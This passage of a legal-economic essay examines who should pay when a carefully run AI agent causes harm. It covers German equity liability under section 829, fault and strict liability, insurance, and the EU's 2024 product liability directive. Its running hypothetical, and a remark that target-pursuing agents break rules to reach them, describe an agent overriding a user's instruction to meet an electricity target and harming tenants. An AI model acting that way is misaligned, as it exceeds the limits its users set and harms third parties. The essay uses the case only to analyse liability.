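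Insurers can cope with much of this uncertainty. Judges also have wide discretion over awards for pain and suffering, yet insurers cover them by averaging over many accidents, and lawyers can look up past awards. When the BGH's joint senates defended flexible awards in 2016, they pointed to a published collection with 3,257 numbered entries. Section 829 produces too few cases for such a collection, but that would soon change if AI agents caused enough harm for the rule to matter.

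A stronger objection is that even a careful manager's liability would depend partly on a tenant's wealth, which he cannot control. Findings of fault are also hard to predict, but he can make one less likely by taking more care. Insurance may not solve this problem, since a judge who counts the policy as part of the manager's means may award more because of it.

When an AI agent does a little harm to many people at once, finding out what each party owns can cost more than the harm. Suppose a faulty ordering agent costs 500 shops €400 each. If a lawyer needs four hours at €200 an hour to establish what one shop and the deployer own, the inquiry costs €800, twice the shop's loss. Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, treats administrative expense as one of the main aspects of accident liability. He includes in it lawyers' fees, the litigants' time and the running of the courts, and an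 inquiry into wealth adds to all three.

The deployer's means need establishing only once, and many large companies publish their accounts, so most of the expense would come from examining the finances of the 500 shops. The second senate also found such inquiries intrusive, because a judge who took a victim's wealth seriously would have to hear evidence about how the victim lives, since some well-off people live modestly and some poor people live lavishly. Judges who set awards for pain and suffering can usually skip the inquiry, but under section 829 they cannot, because the claim itself depends on the gap in wealth between the parties. They could reject small claims on the ground that fairness does not require a payment of €400, but then the 500 shops would get nothing. A fixed scale based on company size would be cheap to apply, but courts would no longer be judging what is fair between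 two parties.

Equity liability is always uncertain, but this is a minor defect as long as the rule covers only people who lack legal capacity, since nobody budgets for a psychotic episode. The uncertainty matters more for companies, which decide every year whether to keep running their agents. China's general loss-sharing clause did apply to careful businesses, but China has since narrowed it.

### Two managers with the same agent

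Two property managers run the same agent on the same settings in neighbouring buildings. A faulty update makes both copies cut the power, and in each building a tenant, a wholesaler, loses goods worth €200,000 and has €200,000 left. One manager's firm is worth €5 million and the other's €150,000. If judges follow the approach of section 829, the first manager will probably pay much or all of the loss and the second will pay nothing. The first manager would also have paid nothing if his tenant had been a supermarket chain worth €50 million.

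The second senate saw no justification for letting compensation for the same suffering depend on whether the injurer is an unskilled labourer or a millionaire, and it feared that judges would grade awards by social class. It also objected to citing section 829 as evidence that financial means should count, because it thought this incompatible with the constitution's view that all human beings have the same worth.

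The joint senates replied that the rule allowing judges to consider every circumstance applies to everybody, so it treats nobody unequally. In their view, inequality could arise only if the same court decided cases differently without an objective reason, and two independent courts may interpret the same rule differently. This does little to answer the richer manager's objection, because a rule that left-handed people pay half would also apply to everybody. The objection depends on whether wealth is a good reason for the difference.

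In version A, it can be fair to make the award depend on the man's wealth, because a full award would take a poor man's livelihood but hardly affect a rich man's. The same reason applies to some extent in version B, since the owner and employees of a small firm can suffer in a similar way. But the wholesaler who happened to rent from the poorer manager receives less compensation as a result, despite having had no more to do with the accident than the manager did.

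A defender of the rule can argue that the same sum is a heavier burden for a poor person than for a rich one. German criminal courts already set fines in daily units based on income, so that a rich thief and a poor one feel the punishment about equally. But damages, unlike fines, are meant to repair harm rather than to punish. The second senate stressed that lawmakers had designed even payments for pain and suffering as compensation, and that the size of the wrong to be made good does not depend on the injurer's wealth.

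The argument is stronger for the spoiled goods. According to the joint senates, judges need discretion over pain and suffering because nobody can really put a price on it, whereas the law compensates financial losses in full. The wholesaler's loss can be calculated from its invoices. Section 829 already makes an exception to full compensation for incapable people, and it is hard to see what about a careful business would justify another.

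Unequal liability also gives poorer companies a competitive advantage. If the richer manager must expect to pay up to €1,000 a year for each building and the poorer one nothing, the poorer one can charge tenants less, and the agents will tend to end up with the firms least able to pay for accidents. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, worries about a similar effect if the law held specialised agents to a higher standard of care. Well-funded developers such as OpenAI and Google might then avoid building them and leave the work to companies that would make less reliable and less safe ones.

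The date on which a court compares the parties' wealth also matters. The second senate noted that if a judge fixes the award according to the injurer's means at the time of judgment, the victim loses the chance other creditors have to collect once the debtor is doing better. A young AI company may be almost broke at the trial and worth billions three years later. A court could declare the company liable and let payment depend on its later means, much as the Frankenthal court did with the boy who had pushed his friend off the garage roof. But then neither side would know for years what the company will have to pay.

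### When the defendant is nearly always richer

The developer in version B is 25,000 times as rich as the wholesaler. Section 829 is meant to be exceptional, but a major developer is richer than practically every household and small business that its agents could harm, so the economic gap would exist in nearly all of their claims. The judge would still have to ask whether fairness requires payment. But if the developer, the product and the precautions are the same every time, little except the victim's own wealth and the seriousness of the loss can distinguish the cases. The rule would come close to strict liability for large companies and fault liability for everyone else. This objection does not apply to the rule for incapable people, because few of them are rich.

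Lawyers who act for companies object on principle. In *Deep Pocket Jurisprudence*, Victor E. Schwartz (2017) writes that an innocent party should not bear the cost of an injury just because the responsible party cannot pay, and complains that some courts have stretched tort law to make innocent parties pay in such cases. Schwartz is an American defence lawyer and was writing for an advocacy group. He assumes that someone else did wrong, but in version B nobody did, so the developer would not be paying for another person's wrong.

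Schwartz's description would be accurate if the manager had been careless and were now bankrupt, and the rule of subsidiarity let the wholesaler claim compensation from the rich developer. The developer would then be paying for the manager's carelessness.

A company's wealth is also a poor measure of anybody's well-being. Suppose the developer's €5 billion belongs to a million shareholders, each with €5,000 in the company. Paying the wholesaler costs each of them 20 cents. On the logarithmic scale, losing the goods reduced the wholesaler's well-being by about 0.69. If every shareholder has €400,000 in total, their losses add up to 0.50, so spreading the loss does some good even though no shareholder is richer than the wholesaler was. If each has only €100,000, their losses add up to 2.0, and moving the loss to them does more harm than leaving it with the wholesaler.

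The developer's accounts look the same in both situations. Many people would still prefer a million losses of 20 cents to a single loss of €200,000, whatever the logarithmic calculation shows. This preference is a good reason to spread losses, but an insurer can spread them for a poor company too. The judge would also have to decide whether to measure the developer's means by its market value, cash or profits, since a company worth €5 billion may be losing money every month.

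If careful developers ought to pay for nearly all the harm their agents do, it would be acceptable for the exception to become the norm. But a statute imposing strict liability would make them pay without any inquiry into means, and it would also cover a developer poorer than its victims.

### What a reduced award does to care

Suppose the manager can pay a technician €1,500 a year to check what the agent is doing, which cuts the yearly chance of losing the €200,000 of goods from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The checks prevent average losses of €3,000 a year, which is more than they cost. A manager who must always pay full compensation will hire the technician, because doing so reduces his expected yearly costs from €4,000 to €2,500 (€1,500 for the technician and €1,000 in expected compensation).

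Now suppose judges award only 40 per cent of the loss, or €80,000, against firms of his size because of their modest means. He then expects to pay €1,900 a year with the check and €1,600 without it, so he cancels the technician and saves €300. His tenants bear the other 60 per cent of any loss, and their expected losses rise by €1,800 a year. With these figures, he would cancel the check whenever the award is less than half the loss.

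The psychotic man would have thrown the switch whatever the percentage, so this objection has no force against equity liability in its original setting.

The calculation leaves out ordinary fault liability, which would still exist. If careful managers have such a check, a manager who cancels it is negligent and owes the full €200,000, however little money he has. His expected payment therefore depends on how often victims can prove negligence. If they succeed after a quarter of the accidents, he pays an average of €110,000 per accident, and going without the check costs him €2,200 a year on average, so he keeps the technician. The table compares three rules and assumes that courts never mistake a careful manager for a careless one.

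| Rule | Expected yearly cost with the check | Without it, if nobody can prove carelessness | How often victims must prove carelessness before he buys the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault liability only | €1,500 | €0 | 37.5% of accidents |
| Fault liability, otherwise an equity award of 40% | €1,900 | €1,600 | 12.5% of accidents |
| Strict liability for the full loss | €2,500 | €4,000 | Never |

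The reduced award gives the manager weaker incentives than strict liability would, but better ones than fault liability alone, which is roughly the law under which the wholesaler gets nothing in version B. The incentive objection therefore supports adopting strict liability rather than leaving the law as it is.

The required rates of proof in the middle row are slightly too low. A quarter of the accidents would have happened even with the technician, and a careless manager does not owe full damages for those if the court can identify them. In that case, the required rates rise to 50 per cent under fault liability alone and to about 17 per cent with the equity award.

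Some kinds of care are almost impossible to prove or disprove, such as how attentively the manager read the agent's logs or how long an engineer at the developer thought about one odd test result. Victims may almost never be able to prove that such care was lacking, and the reduced award then distorts the decision about how much care to take, as in the simple calculation.

Courts also rarely ask whether a careful person should have used the agent less. Shavell's *Strict Liability Versus Negligence* (1980) shows that someone who pays for every accident considers how often to engage in an activity as well as how carefully. Suppose the agent saves the manager €2,200 a year in electricity. Run carefully, it costs €2,500 a year, including €1,000 in losses to the tenants, so the manager and tenants together would be better off without it. A manager who pays for all the losses will switch the agent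 off. One who expects to pay 40 per cent of them faces a cost of €1,900 and will keep it running, as will one who is liable only for fault.

### Injurers who cannot pay in full

Even full liability does not always create adequate incentives. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyses people whose assets are smaller than the harm they might do. Someone with $30,000 can lose no more from a $100,000 liability than from a $30,000 one. Such people engage in risky activities too much and take too little care.

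In the technician example, suppose the manager's firm can lose at most what it owns. Under strict liability, the check reduces the chance of losing everything by 1.5 percentage points, so it is worth paying €1,500 for only if the firm has more than €100,000. If the manager is liable only for fault and victims can always prove it, the check removes the whole 2 per cent risk of having to pay, so he buys it once the firm has more than €75,000. This illustrates Shavell's result that fault liability gives poor injurers a stronger incentive to take care, because proper care frees them from liability entirely, whereas under strict liability it only makes liability less likely.

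This weakens the incentive objection for the poorest firms. A manager with €60,000 would not pay for the technician under any of these rules, so a judge who reduces the award against him does not make him less careful. The reduction weakens the incentive to take precautions among firms that could have paid the award in full.

But the reply about fault liability also becomes weaker. If the firm has €100,000 and would have to pay an €80,000 equity award even without fault, a finding of carelessness can cost it only another €20,000. Victims would then have to prove carelessness after three quarters of the accidents, rather than one in eight, for the manager to buy the check.

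Friehe (2007) qualifies Shavell's result by showing, in the same framework, that under strict liability, injurers who dislike risk and cannot pay in full may take more care than those who can. The thresholds above assume a manager who cares only about averages. An owner with much less than €100,000 who is afraid of losing the whole business might still pay for the technician.

Poor injurers also have little reason to buy insurance. If a person with $30,000 in assets insures against the full $100,000 of harm, 70% of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise have fallen on the victim. Poor deployers have even less reason to insure under equity liability, because they may owe nothing.

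Legislatures can require insurance, and Shavell thinks this would improve people's decisions about whether to engage in an activity, because the premium reflects the expected harm. The effect on care depends on what the insurer can observe. An insurer can easily check whether the manager has put a lock on the cold store's circuit breaker and charge less if he has. But it is hard to check how closely he watched the trials, and a fully insured manager who pays the same premium either way may stop watching.

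A legislature could instead require a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005) explained that, under strict liability, people whose assets at least equal the possible harm take the right amount of care and choose the right activities. In his earlier article, he pointed out that the requirement excludes too many people. If every deployer needed €200,000, a manager with €150,000 could not use the agent, although he could easily afford the €1,000 a year in harm that a carefully run agent causes its neighbours on average.

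### Using wealth to choose who pays

Wealth is still relevant despite these objections. The €200,000 is half of what the wholesaler had, and the developer would hardly notice it. It would be odd for the law to ignore this completely. Lawmakers can consider wealth when they write a rule, even if judges do not consider it when they apply one.

*Tort Law in a World of Scarce Compensatory Resources*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, defends this kind of distinction. The extent of a tort duty depends on how heavily it burdens the ordinary person who has it, across the whole class of cases. Average wealth, liability insurance and the replacement of debtors' prison by bankruptcy all affect that burden. On this view, a legislature can reasonably impose a stricter duty on companies that run AI agents because such companies can generally afford insurance. The rich manager and the poor one would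 then have the same duty.

Kolt would use wealth differently, allocating liability among the companies behind an agent according to each one's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy it. Kolt's reason is that each company could point to the agent's autonomy if the law only looked for somebody to blame. Judges or lawmakers would instead look at who had the results of safety tests, who could change the agent's design or operation, and who had the technical and financial resources.

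This compares the wealth of the companies behind the agent and ignores the victim's. The developer might have to pay instead of the manager, but the claim would be for €200,000 whether the victim was a struggling wholesaler or a supermarket chain. The 500 shops would not have to disclose their finances. A company would still have to pay partly because it was rich, which Victor Schwartz would presumably dislike, but it would be a company that helped build or run the agent.

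The two parts of Kolt's test can identify different parties. Suppose a start-up with €100,000 built the property manager's agent on top of a model from the €5 billion developer, and the start-up's engineers wrote the instructions that made the electricity target so important. The start-up was best placed to prevent the loss, and the developer is best able to pay for it. Shavell's work suggests a way to choose between them, because extending liability to another party reduces risk to the extent that it has assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. The developer could, for example, refuse to supply start-ups that have no insurance, or insist on testing their agents before release. If it can do neither, making it pay compensates the wholesaler but does little to prevent the next accident. *Optimal Structure of Penalties with Judgment-Proof Injurers* (Pommey, 2026) studies a closely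 related problem, in which a firm's principal hires somebody who may be unable to pay the penalty and whose efforts to prevent accidents nobody can observe.

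## What other liability rules leave uncovered

A judge considers equity liability only after the ordinary claims have failed. The wholesaler's lawyer in version B would therefore look first at several other rules and proposals that make somebody pay for a machine's mistake. If one of them covers the spoiled goods, the wholesaler does not need equity liability.

### A standard of care for the agent itself

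The manager and the developer in version B were careful, but the agent did something a careful caretaker would not have done. A court could ask whether the agent fell below the standard of care and, if it did, order a human or a company to pay.

Ryan Abbott, a law professor, proposed something like this in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018). If a machine is safer than a reasonable person, Abbott would judge its actions under negligence law and hold its supplier liable when a reasonable person would have acted differently. Abbott worried that companies facing strict liability for machines, but only negligence liability for people, would keep using people even where machines would cause fewer accidents. A careful company would still be liable under this negligence test. In version B, the developer would owe €200,000 although none of its engineers did anything wrong.

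The choice of standard decides many cases. In 2019 the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies advised the European Commission to judge autonomous systems by the standard for human helpers until the systems outperform them, and then to compare them with other available technology that the operator could be expected to use. Suppose, as before, that agents of this type spoil stock in one building in 10,000 each year and human caretakers in one in 1,000. Because the agents do better, courts would compare the agent with its competitors. If every agent on the market sometimes cuts power to a cold store to meet a target, the wholesaler may lose. A court can avoid that result by asking what the available technology could have done, as the American judges did with the tugboats that carried no radios.

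### The agent as an employee

The Expert Group also suggested, on grounds of equal treatment, that businesses using a machine in place of a human helper should be liable for it as they would be for the human. If the manager in version B had employed a caretaker, the wholesaler could have relied on the rules on employers' liability. On this argument, replacing the caretaker with software should not make the wholesaler worse off.

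Germany's rule on employers, section 831 of its civil code, fits software better than most. The employee must have caused the harm unlawfully but need not have been at fault, so it does not matter that an agent cannot be blamed. German courts do not hold the employer liable if the employee behaved as any careful person would have, so the agent's conduct must again be compared with that of an imagined adult. The agent in version B fails that test. Courts then presume that the employer was careless unless the employer proves otherwise.

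The manager in version B can do so. A manager who had kept no record of his trials, or could not explain why he chose this agent over others, might well lose. Applying section 831 by analogy would therefore help victims who cannot prove carelessness, but it would not help the wholesaler against a manager with good records.

In England, France and the Netherlands, employers cannot avoid liability by showing that they took care, so the obstacle there is the traditional requirement that the employee committed a tort. If courts dropped that requirement for software, the manager would owe the full €200,000, roughly the result Beckers and Teubner recommend.

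The comparison with an employee is weaker if the manager uses an agent that the developer still controls. Section 831 covers helpers who work under the employer's instructions, and usually not independent contractors. The manager sets the agent's target and can switch it off, as he could direct a caretaker. But if the agent runs on the developer's servers and the developer can change its behaviour overnight, the manager looks more like a customer of a cleaning company that sends its own staff. I think the manager's instructions should count for more than the developer's control, because he decides what the agent is supposed to achieve in his building, but a court could reasonably disagree.

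German courts have already treated automatic output as a company's own act in cases that do not require fault. In February 2024 the Kiel regional court (6 O 151/23) ruled against a business information portal whose software had wrongly reported that a company was to be struck off the register for lack of assets. The portal argued that the process was fully automatic, but the court held it responsible for what it published because it had chosen to use the software. The company wanted the portal to stop and to pay its legal costs, and German courts can order a wrongdoer to stop without finding fault. Compensation for a loss like the wholesaler's normally does require fault.

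### The agent as an animal

Animals are the oldest example of something that acts by itself and cannot be blamed. German courts hold keepers strictly liable because animals behave unpredictably, a reason that also fits AI agents fairly well. The keeper, in their view, is whoever decides what happens to the animal, pays for it and benefits from it. In version B, that is clearly the manager.

The German rule would still not help the wholesaler, because keepers of working animals can escape liability by proving their care. The civil code originally made all keepers strictly liable, but the legislature added this exception in 1908 after farmers objected. The distinction would produce odd results for software. A pensioner whose agent runs a model railway would be strictly liable for a fire, while a property company whose agent runs two hundred buildings could prove its care and pay nothing. The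 exception protected people who needed animals for their living, and it is hard to see why a company that uses agents to save money deserves the same protection.

Under American law, owners of wild animals are strictly liable for harm the animals cause, and owners of domestic animals are strictly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that the animal had an abnormally dangerous tendency. If courts applied the rule for domestic animals to agents, the first victim of a new kind of misbehaviour would get nothing, though later victims would be fully compensated. Once a developer reported that its agent switches off tenants' equipment to meet a target, every user who read the report would know of the tendency, like the owner of a dog that has already bitten someone.

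A French claimant needs neither analogy, because French courts have since 1930 held people strictly liable for things in their custody, meaning things they use, direct and control. A French wholesaler could argue that the manager had custody of the switching equipment, or of the software if software counts as a thing. The manager would reply that the developer controlled how the agent made decisions. French courts have sometimes split custody this way, for example when an oxygen cylinder exploded in transit and they had to decide whether the carrier or the manufacturer had custody of its inner structure. So the loss in version B may be uncovered in Germany but give rise to an ordinary, if disputed, claim in France.

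### The new product liability rules

Manufacturers in the European Union have been strictly liable for defective products since the 1980s, but lawyers disputed whether software was a product. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* settles this by including software in its definition of a product. It applies to products that reach the market or go into service after 8 December 2026.

The claim is against the manufacturer, which in version B is the developer. A property manager who only uses an agent is not a manufacturer. He would be one if he built the agent himself, perhaps with the help of an AI coding tool, because the definition includes people who develop a product for their own use. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it back into use also counts as a manufacturer.

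A product is defective under Article 7 if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers, among other things, the product's instructions, its foreseeable uses, the effect of other connected products and any ability to learn after its sale. The test does not depend on fault, so if a developer sells an agent for use in buildings, and the agent cuts the power to a cold store after the user told it to keep the tenants' equipment running, the agent is probably defective even if the developer tested it thoroughly.

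The developer's best defence, in Article 11, is to prove that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. It is not enough that this developer had never seen such behaviour, because the European Court of Justice held in 1997, on the same defence in the older directive, that the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. In a 2009 case about airbags, Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked whether the general risk of the chosen design was recognisable, rather than the particular defect. On that reading, a developer whose agents pursue targets could hardly claim in late 2026 that nobody knew such agents break rules to reach them.

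Manufacturers of ordinary goods can also escape liability if the defect arose only after the sale. Article 11 removes this defence when the defect comes from software the manufacturer still controls, including when an update or the lack of a necessary security update caused it. Most developers can update their agents at any time, so they usually remain responsible for as long as they keep that ability.

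Articles 9 and 10 make the claim easier to prove. If a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible and requests it, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence in an understandable form, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer does not comply, or if an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer may rebut each of these presumptions.

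None of this helps the wholesaler. Article 5 allows only natural persons to claim, so a wholesaler that is a company is excluded. A wholesaler who trades in their own name is a natural person, but Article 6 excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, such as stock for sale. The article also excludes business data and does not cover purely financial losses.

Suppose a private collector keeps €200,000 worth of wine for her own cellar in the room next to the wholesaler's, and the same power cut ruins it. She can claim the whole sum from the developer, now that the old €500 excess for property damage has gone. The wholesaler has no claim under the directive. The directive also covers property with mixed uses, such as a van that a baker uses for deliveries during the week and for family trips on Sundays.

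The European Union chose this limit because it wanted to protect consumers and other individuals, and it expects businesses to protect themselves with contracts and insurance. The wholesaler has no contract with the developer, but it could have insured its stock. National lawmakers can also change the limit. In a 2009 case about a generator fire at a hospital in Lyon, the European Court of Justice held that the old directive did not stop France from giving the same claim for damage to professional property, which French product liability law has covered for decades. The new directive forbids stricter national rules only for the protection of consumers and other natural persons, so countries can probably still protect wholesalers.

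Germany has not done this in its product liability statute. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a government bill from February, repeats both limits in its first section. A German business can fall back on the older case law about manufacturers under section 823, which does cover business property. In a 1968 case about a farmer who lost more than 4,000 hens after a vet used contaminated vaccine, the Federal Court of Justice held that once the customer proves that the product left the factory defective, the manufacturer must prove that it was not at fault. The wholesaler can use this rule against the developer and will win if the developer's test records are incomplete, but in version B the records are complete and show that the developer was careful.

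### Which countries are ready

Member states had to write the directive into their own law by 9 December 2026. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve more had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public moves.

The Bundestag passed the German act on 8 October, and it appeared in the Federal Law Gazette on 27 October (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). The act covers apps, cloud services and AI systems. Nicolas, in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), calls it the first comprehensive revision since 1989. In Austria, consultation on a ministry draft ended on 12 November, but the government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026).

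A state's delay in implementing a directive can cost a private victim money. A directive binds states but does not by itself create duties between private parties, so the wine collector cannot sue the developer on the directive alone if her country has not passed a new statute. Courts there must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and she may be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay, but that is a poor substitute for a claim against the developer.

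The older rules still apply to agents that came onto the market before the deadline, including the manager's agent if it was released in spring 2026. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update after the deadline may bring an older product under the new rules. Developers often replace the model that runs an agent, and a victim could argue that each later replacement made the agent a new product.

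Member states also make different choices under the directive. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. The collector would therefore have a stronger claim in Finland than in Germany.

### The proposals that fell away

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law for fault-based claims, the AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts order providers of AI systems to hand over evidence. Under certain conditions, it would also have presumed a causal link between a defendant's fault and the system's output (Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* summarises the main provisions). Both businesses and individuals could have used it.

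On 11 February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would probably withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among the member states. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that this followed US Vice President JD Vance's criticism of European AI regulation at the AI Action Summit in Paris, but adds that the proposal's prospects were already poor. Poland, which then chaired the Council of the EU, wanted to continue working on it, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The Commission nevertheless withdrew it, and the notice appeared in the Official Journal on 6 October 2025 (EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025). The Commission had promised to consider another proposal or a different approach (ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability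 directive*).

The withdrawal changes nothing in version B, because the proposal required fault and nobody was at fault. It matters more to a wholesaler who suspects that the manager or developer was careless but cannot prove it. The new product rules made proof easier for private victims, and the withdrawn proposal would have done something similar for businesses. Ebers, Gsell and colleagues (2025), in *Neue europäische Produkthaftung*, expect the product directive to influence legal thinking widely because there are no European tort rules for AI for now.

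In October 2020 the European Parliament went further and asked the Commission to propose strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI systems, meaning those who control a risk connected with the system and benefit from its use. Operators would have had to carry insurance and could have avoided liability only by proving force majeure, not by arguing that the system acted on its own. Parliament suggested capping compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property, including the property of companies.

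If the list of high-risk systems had included software for running buildings, the manager would have owed the wholesaler the full €200,000 and his insurer would have paid. For all other systems, Parliament proposed presuming the operator at fault unless he showed that he had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed the updates. The manager in version B did all that, so if his software was not on the list, he would have paid nothing under this plan either.

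In the United States the most relevant text is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The wholesaler is a third party and nobody intended the agent to cut the power, so the draft would cover version B more directly than anything now in force in Europe. But it is far from becoming law, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Because it targets model developers, a victim might also have to argue about who is responsible when a start-up built the agent on another company's model.

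### The harms that remain

If the new product rules are in force in Germany, courts accept none of the disputed analogies, and every human involved was careful, victims of at least five kinds of harm still have no claim or a doubtful one.

- **Damage to business property.** The wholesaler loses goods worth €200,000 and has €200,000 left. The manager's firm is worth €300,000.
- **Injuries from a defect nobody could have discovered.** An agent cuts the power to a stairlift, and the tenant on it falls and suffers lasting harm. Her loss is €80,000 and she owns €20,000. The developer proves that nobody could have known of the flaw.
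- **Damage by free software from outside any business.** The directive exempts open-source software that its authors develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A pensioner with savings of €40,000 uses such an agent to run his home, and it floods the flat below. The neighbour loses furniture worth €30,000 and has €50,000 left.
- **Loss of business data.** An agent deletes another small firm's records from a server they share, which costs that firm €100,000. The two firms are about equally rich.
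- **Purely financial loss.** A faulty ordering agent costs 500 shops €400 each.

Lawmakers could respond in three main ways. They could adopt a rule modelled on section 829 that lets a judge order the deployer to pay on grounds of equity. They could make deployers strictly liable and require them to insure, with cover of, say, €1 million. Or they could make deployers strictly liable without requiring insurance, and let the judge reduce the award if the deployer has modest means. The table shows roughly what each victim would receive.

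| Harm | Equity award | Strict liability with compulsory insurance | Strict liability with possible reduction, deployer uninsured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesaler's goods, €200,000 | Probably nothing | €200,000 | €200,000 or somewhat less |
| Injured tenant, €80,000 | Probably much or all | €80,000 | €80,000 |
| Flooded flat, €30,000 | Nothing | €30,000 | Probably only part |
| Business records, €100,000 | Probably nothing | €100,000 if the statute covers data | Up to €100,000 on the same condition |
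| 500 shops, €400 each | Nothing | Nothing, unless the statute covers purely financial loss | Nothing, unless the statute covers purely financial loss |

The equity award works well only for the tenant. The manager's firm is fifteen times as rich as she is and her injury is serious, so a judge has good reasons to order payment, though the part for pain and suffering would face the stricter test from the cyclist's case. The other victims' claims fail because the economic gap is missing or too small. The manager is only one and a half times as rich as the wholesaler, the two firms on the server are equally rich, and the neighbour is richer than the pensioner. If judges could order the developer to pay instead, there would be a large enough gap in nearly every case, but such a rule brings its own problems.

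An equity claim would also be slow. The wholesaler would first have to find out whether the manager or the developer had been careless, because carelessness would give it an ordinary claim for the full sum. It could ask for an equity award only after losing that argument. It would pay for two disputes, one about care and one about wealth. Under strict liability, the court has to establish only that the agent caused the loss.

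Strict liability needs a clear trigger. If deployers must pay for all harm an agent causes, they are liable even when a wrong wiring plan misled the agent. A legislature may accept that, as it does for cars. If it instead makes deployers pay only when the agent behaves worse than a careful person would, lawyers will argue about the right standard in every case, but they will not have to argue about the parties' finances.

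Compulsory insurance pays the wholesaler and the neighbour in full without ruining anybody. It is easiest to enforce against businesses, which regulators can inspect. It is harder to enforce against the pensioner, because he downloaded a free program and no authority knows he has it. Number plates make uninsured cars easy to notice, but nothing similar exists for an agent on a home computer. If the pensioner had not bought the compulsory cover, the neighbour would depend on a fund or on the pensioner's household policy, if it covers software.

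A power to reduce the award protects the pensioner better than the neighbour. The pensioner would lose three quarters of his savings by paying in full, and a judge could well think that too harsh. A judge is less likely to reduce the award against the manager, because although €200,000 is two thirds of what his firm is worth, the firm is a business that chose to run an agent. The Dutch code, the best-known model, does not let a judge reduce the award below the amount for which the debtor was insured or legally required to be insured. A reduction clause with this limit has little effect on losses that compulsory insurance covers.

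A judge's power to reduce damages becomes useful when the loss exceeds the insurance cover. Suppose an agent starts a fire that destroys goods worth €3 million. The insurer pays €1 million, and the manager's firm, worth €300,000, owes the remaining €2 million. Without a reduction, the firm goes bankrupt and the victim recovers at most €1.3 million. With a reduction, the judge might let the firm keep enough to stay in business and pay by instalments. Germany usually provides similar protection through fixed liability ceilings, such as those for car keepers, which are the same for small and large firms. A 1967 ministry draft of a general reduction clause never became law.

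European law limits where lawmakers could use such a clause. Article 15 of the product directive forbids national law to limit liability under the directive, so a judge could not reduce what a developer owes the wine collector, however poor the developer is. The same would apply to a manager who had built his own agent. The clause could protect only people liable as deployers under a separate national rule. Because Article 2 leaves national liability untouched only on grounds other than a defect, that rule would need another basis, such as the decision to put an agent to work. Denmark is already testing this boundary with its own rules for distributors.

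The shops are the hardest case for every remedy. Like the factory that lost only a day's production, they have no damaged property, so even a very rich deployer would owe them nothing under section 829. German strict liability statutes have also generally covered only harm to people and property. One reason is that financial losses can spread without limit. If the agent's mistaken orders lead the shops to cancel their deliveries, the loss passes to the wholesalers, the hauliers and the hauliers' suppliers, and an insurer could not estimate the total in advance. A legislature could still cover the direct losses of businesses whose accounts the agent handled, up to a fixed sum per accident, but those businesses will usually have a contract with the deployer or the developer in which they can deal with the risk.
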